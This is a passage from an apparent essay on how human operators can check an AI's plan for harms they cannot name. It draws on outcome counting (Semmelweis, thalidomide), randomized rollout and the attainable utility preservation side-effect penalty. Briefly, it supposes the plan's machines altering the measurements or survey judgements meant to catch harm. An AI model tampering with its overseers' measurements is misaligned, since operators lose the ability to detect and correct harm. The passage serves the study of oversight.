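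The operator could ask an AI to write the list. The AI might then define some property Q in its own terms, recommend it as a measure of healthy soil, and prove that the plan preserves it. Lean could check every line of that proof, but the operator would still have to decide whether Q was worth preserving and whether anything else was missing. Those decisions take the same concepts the operator needed to judge the plan itself.

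### Counting deaths without knowing the cause

The best reply is that operators may not need to name the effect if it eventually changes something they already measure, such as health or survival. This fits Christiano's claim that the only consequences that matter are those people can understand.

Doctors in Vienna detected a harm by comparing death rates before anyone had an adequate concept of its cause. In the 1840s, the city's general hospital had two maternity clinics, which admitted women on alternate days. From 1841 to 1846, about 9.9 percent of mothers died in the first clinic, compared with 3.4 percent in the second. The first clinic trained medical students, who often came there after dissecting corpses. The second trained midwives. Ignaz Semmelweis knew nothing of bacteria, but in May 1847 he had the first clinic's staff wash their hands in a chlorine solution. The clinic's death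 rate fell from 18.3 percent in April to about 2 percent in June.

Semmelweis could learn this because the clinics treated thousands of women, the harm appeared within days, and admission on alternate days made the two groups comparable. The hospital could also change its practice once it knew. The trial of encainide and flecainide had similar advantages. Its researchers counted every death, so they did not have to predict how the drugs might kill people. If they had counted only irregular heartbeats, the drugs would have looked successful.

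A plan that affects a whole region at once leaves no unaffected area to compare it with. If deaths rose after it began, people would argue over whether the plan, the weather or something else caused the rise. An operator can sometimes fix this by first introducing the plan in a few randomly chosen districts and waiting for results, provided its effects stay inside those districts.

Broad measures also detect small harms poorly. Suppose 1 percent of people die each year anyway, and a plan kills one more person in every thousand. A one-year trial would need about 163,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the increase at the usual 5 percent significance level. If the plan instead gave one person in a thousand a disease never seen before, a trial of 3,000 people would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one case. The sedative thalidomide, on sale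 in West Germany from 1957, caused a limb malformation that was otherwise so rare that a few doctors connected it with the drug in 1961. By then the drug had injured thousands of children.

The measurements also have to be independent of the plan. A count of deaths kept by local doctors would be hard for the machines in the soil to alter, but a survey of how satisfied people are would be useless if the machines affected their judgement. The operator who approved the plan also needs time to act on the result. If the plan does its damage over thirty years, or all at once at the end, the death count would rise too late for that.

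Where waiting for harm is too dangerous, an operator can ask whether people could undo the plan. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2020), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, turn a version of this question into a penalty on an AI agent's actions. In simplified form:

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Here Qᵢ(s, a) is how well the agent could achieve some other goal i if it took action a in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing. An action that closes off options, such as pushing a box into a corner where nobody can retrieve it, changes many of these values and gets a large penalty. In small grid worlds, the method avoided side effects even when the researchers chose the other goals at random, so nobody had to say in advance that the box mattered.

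The agent calculates the penalty in its own world model, so the penalty could in principle include an effect that people have no name for. But it protects the agent's options, which may differ from people's, and it depends on the agent's model being right. In 1930 no chemist knew that chlorine from CFCs would destroy ozone. If the agent's model left this out too, the penalty for releasing CFCs would not include the damage to ozone.

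A simpler question, how long CFCs would last in the air, might have worked better in that case. CFCs were attractive partly because they hardly react with anything, so a chemist in 1930 could have guessed that they would stay in the air for a very long time and that nobody could quickly stop any harm they turned out to do. That would have been a reason to limit their release until people knew more, even without knowing anything about ozone. But lasting a long time in the air isn't evidence of danger. Argon lasts even longer, makes up almost 1 percent of the air, and does no harm there.
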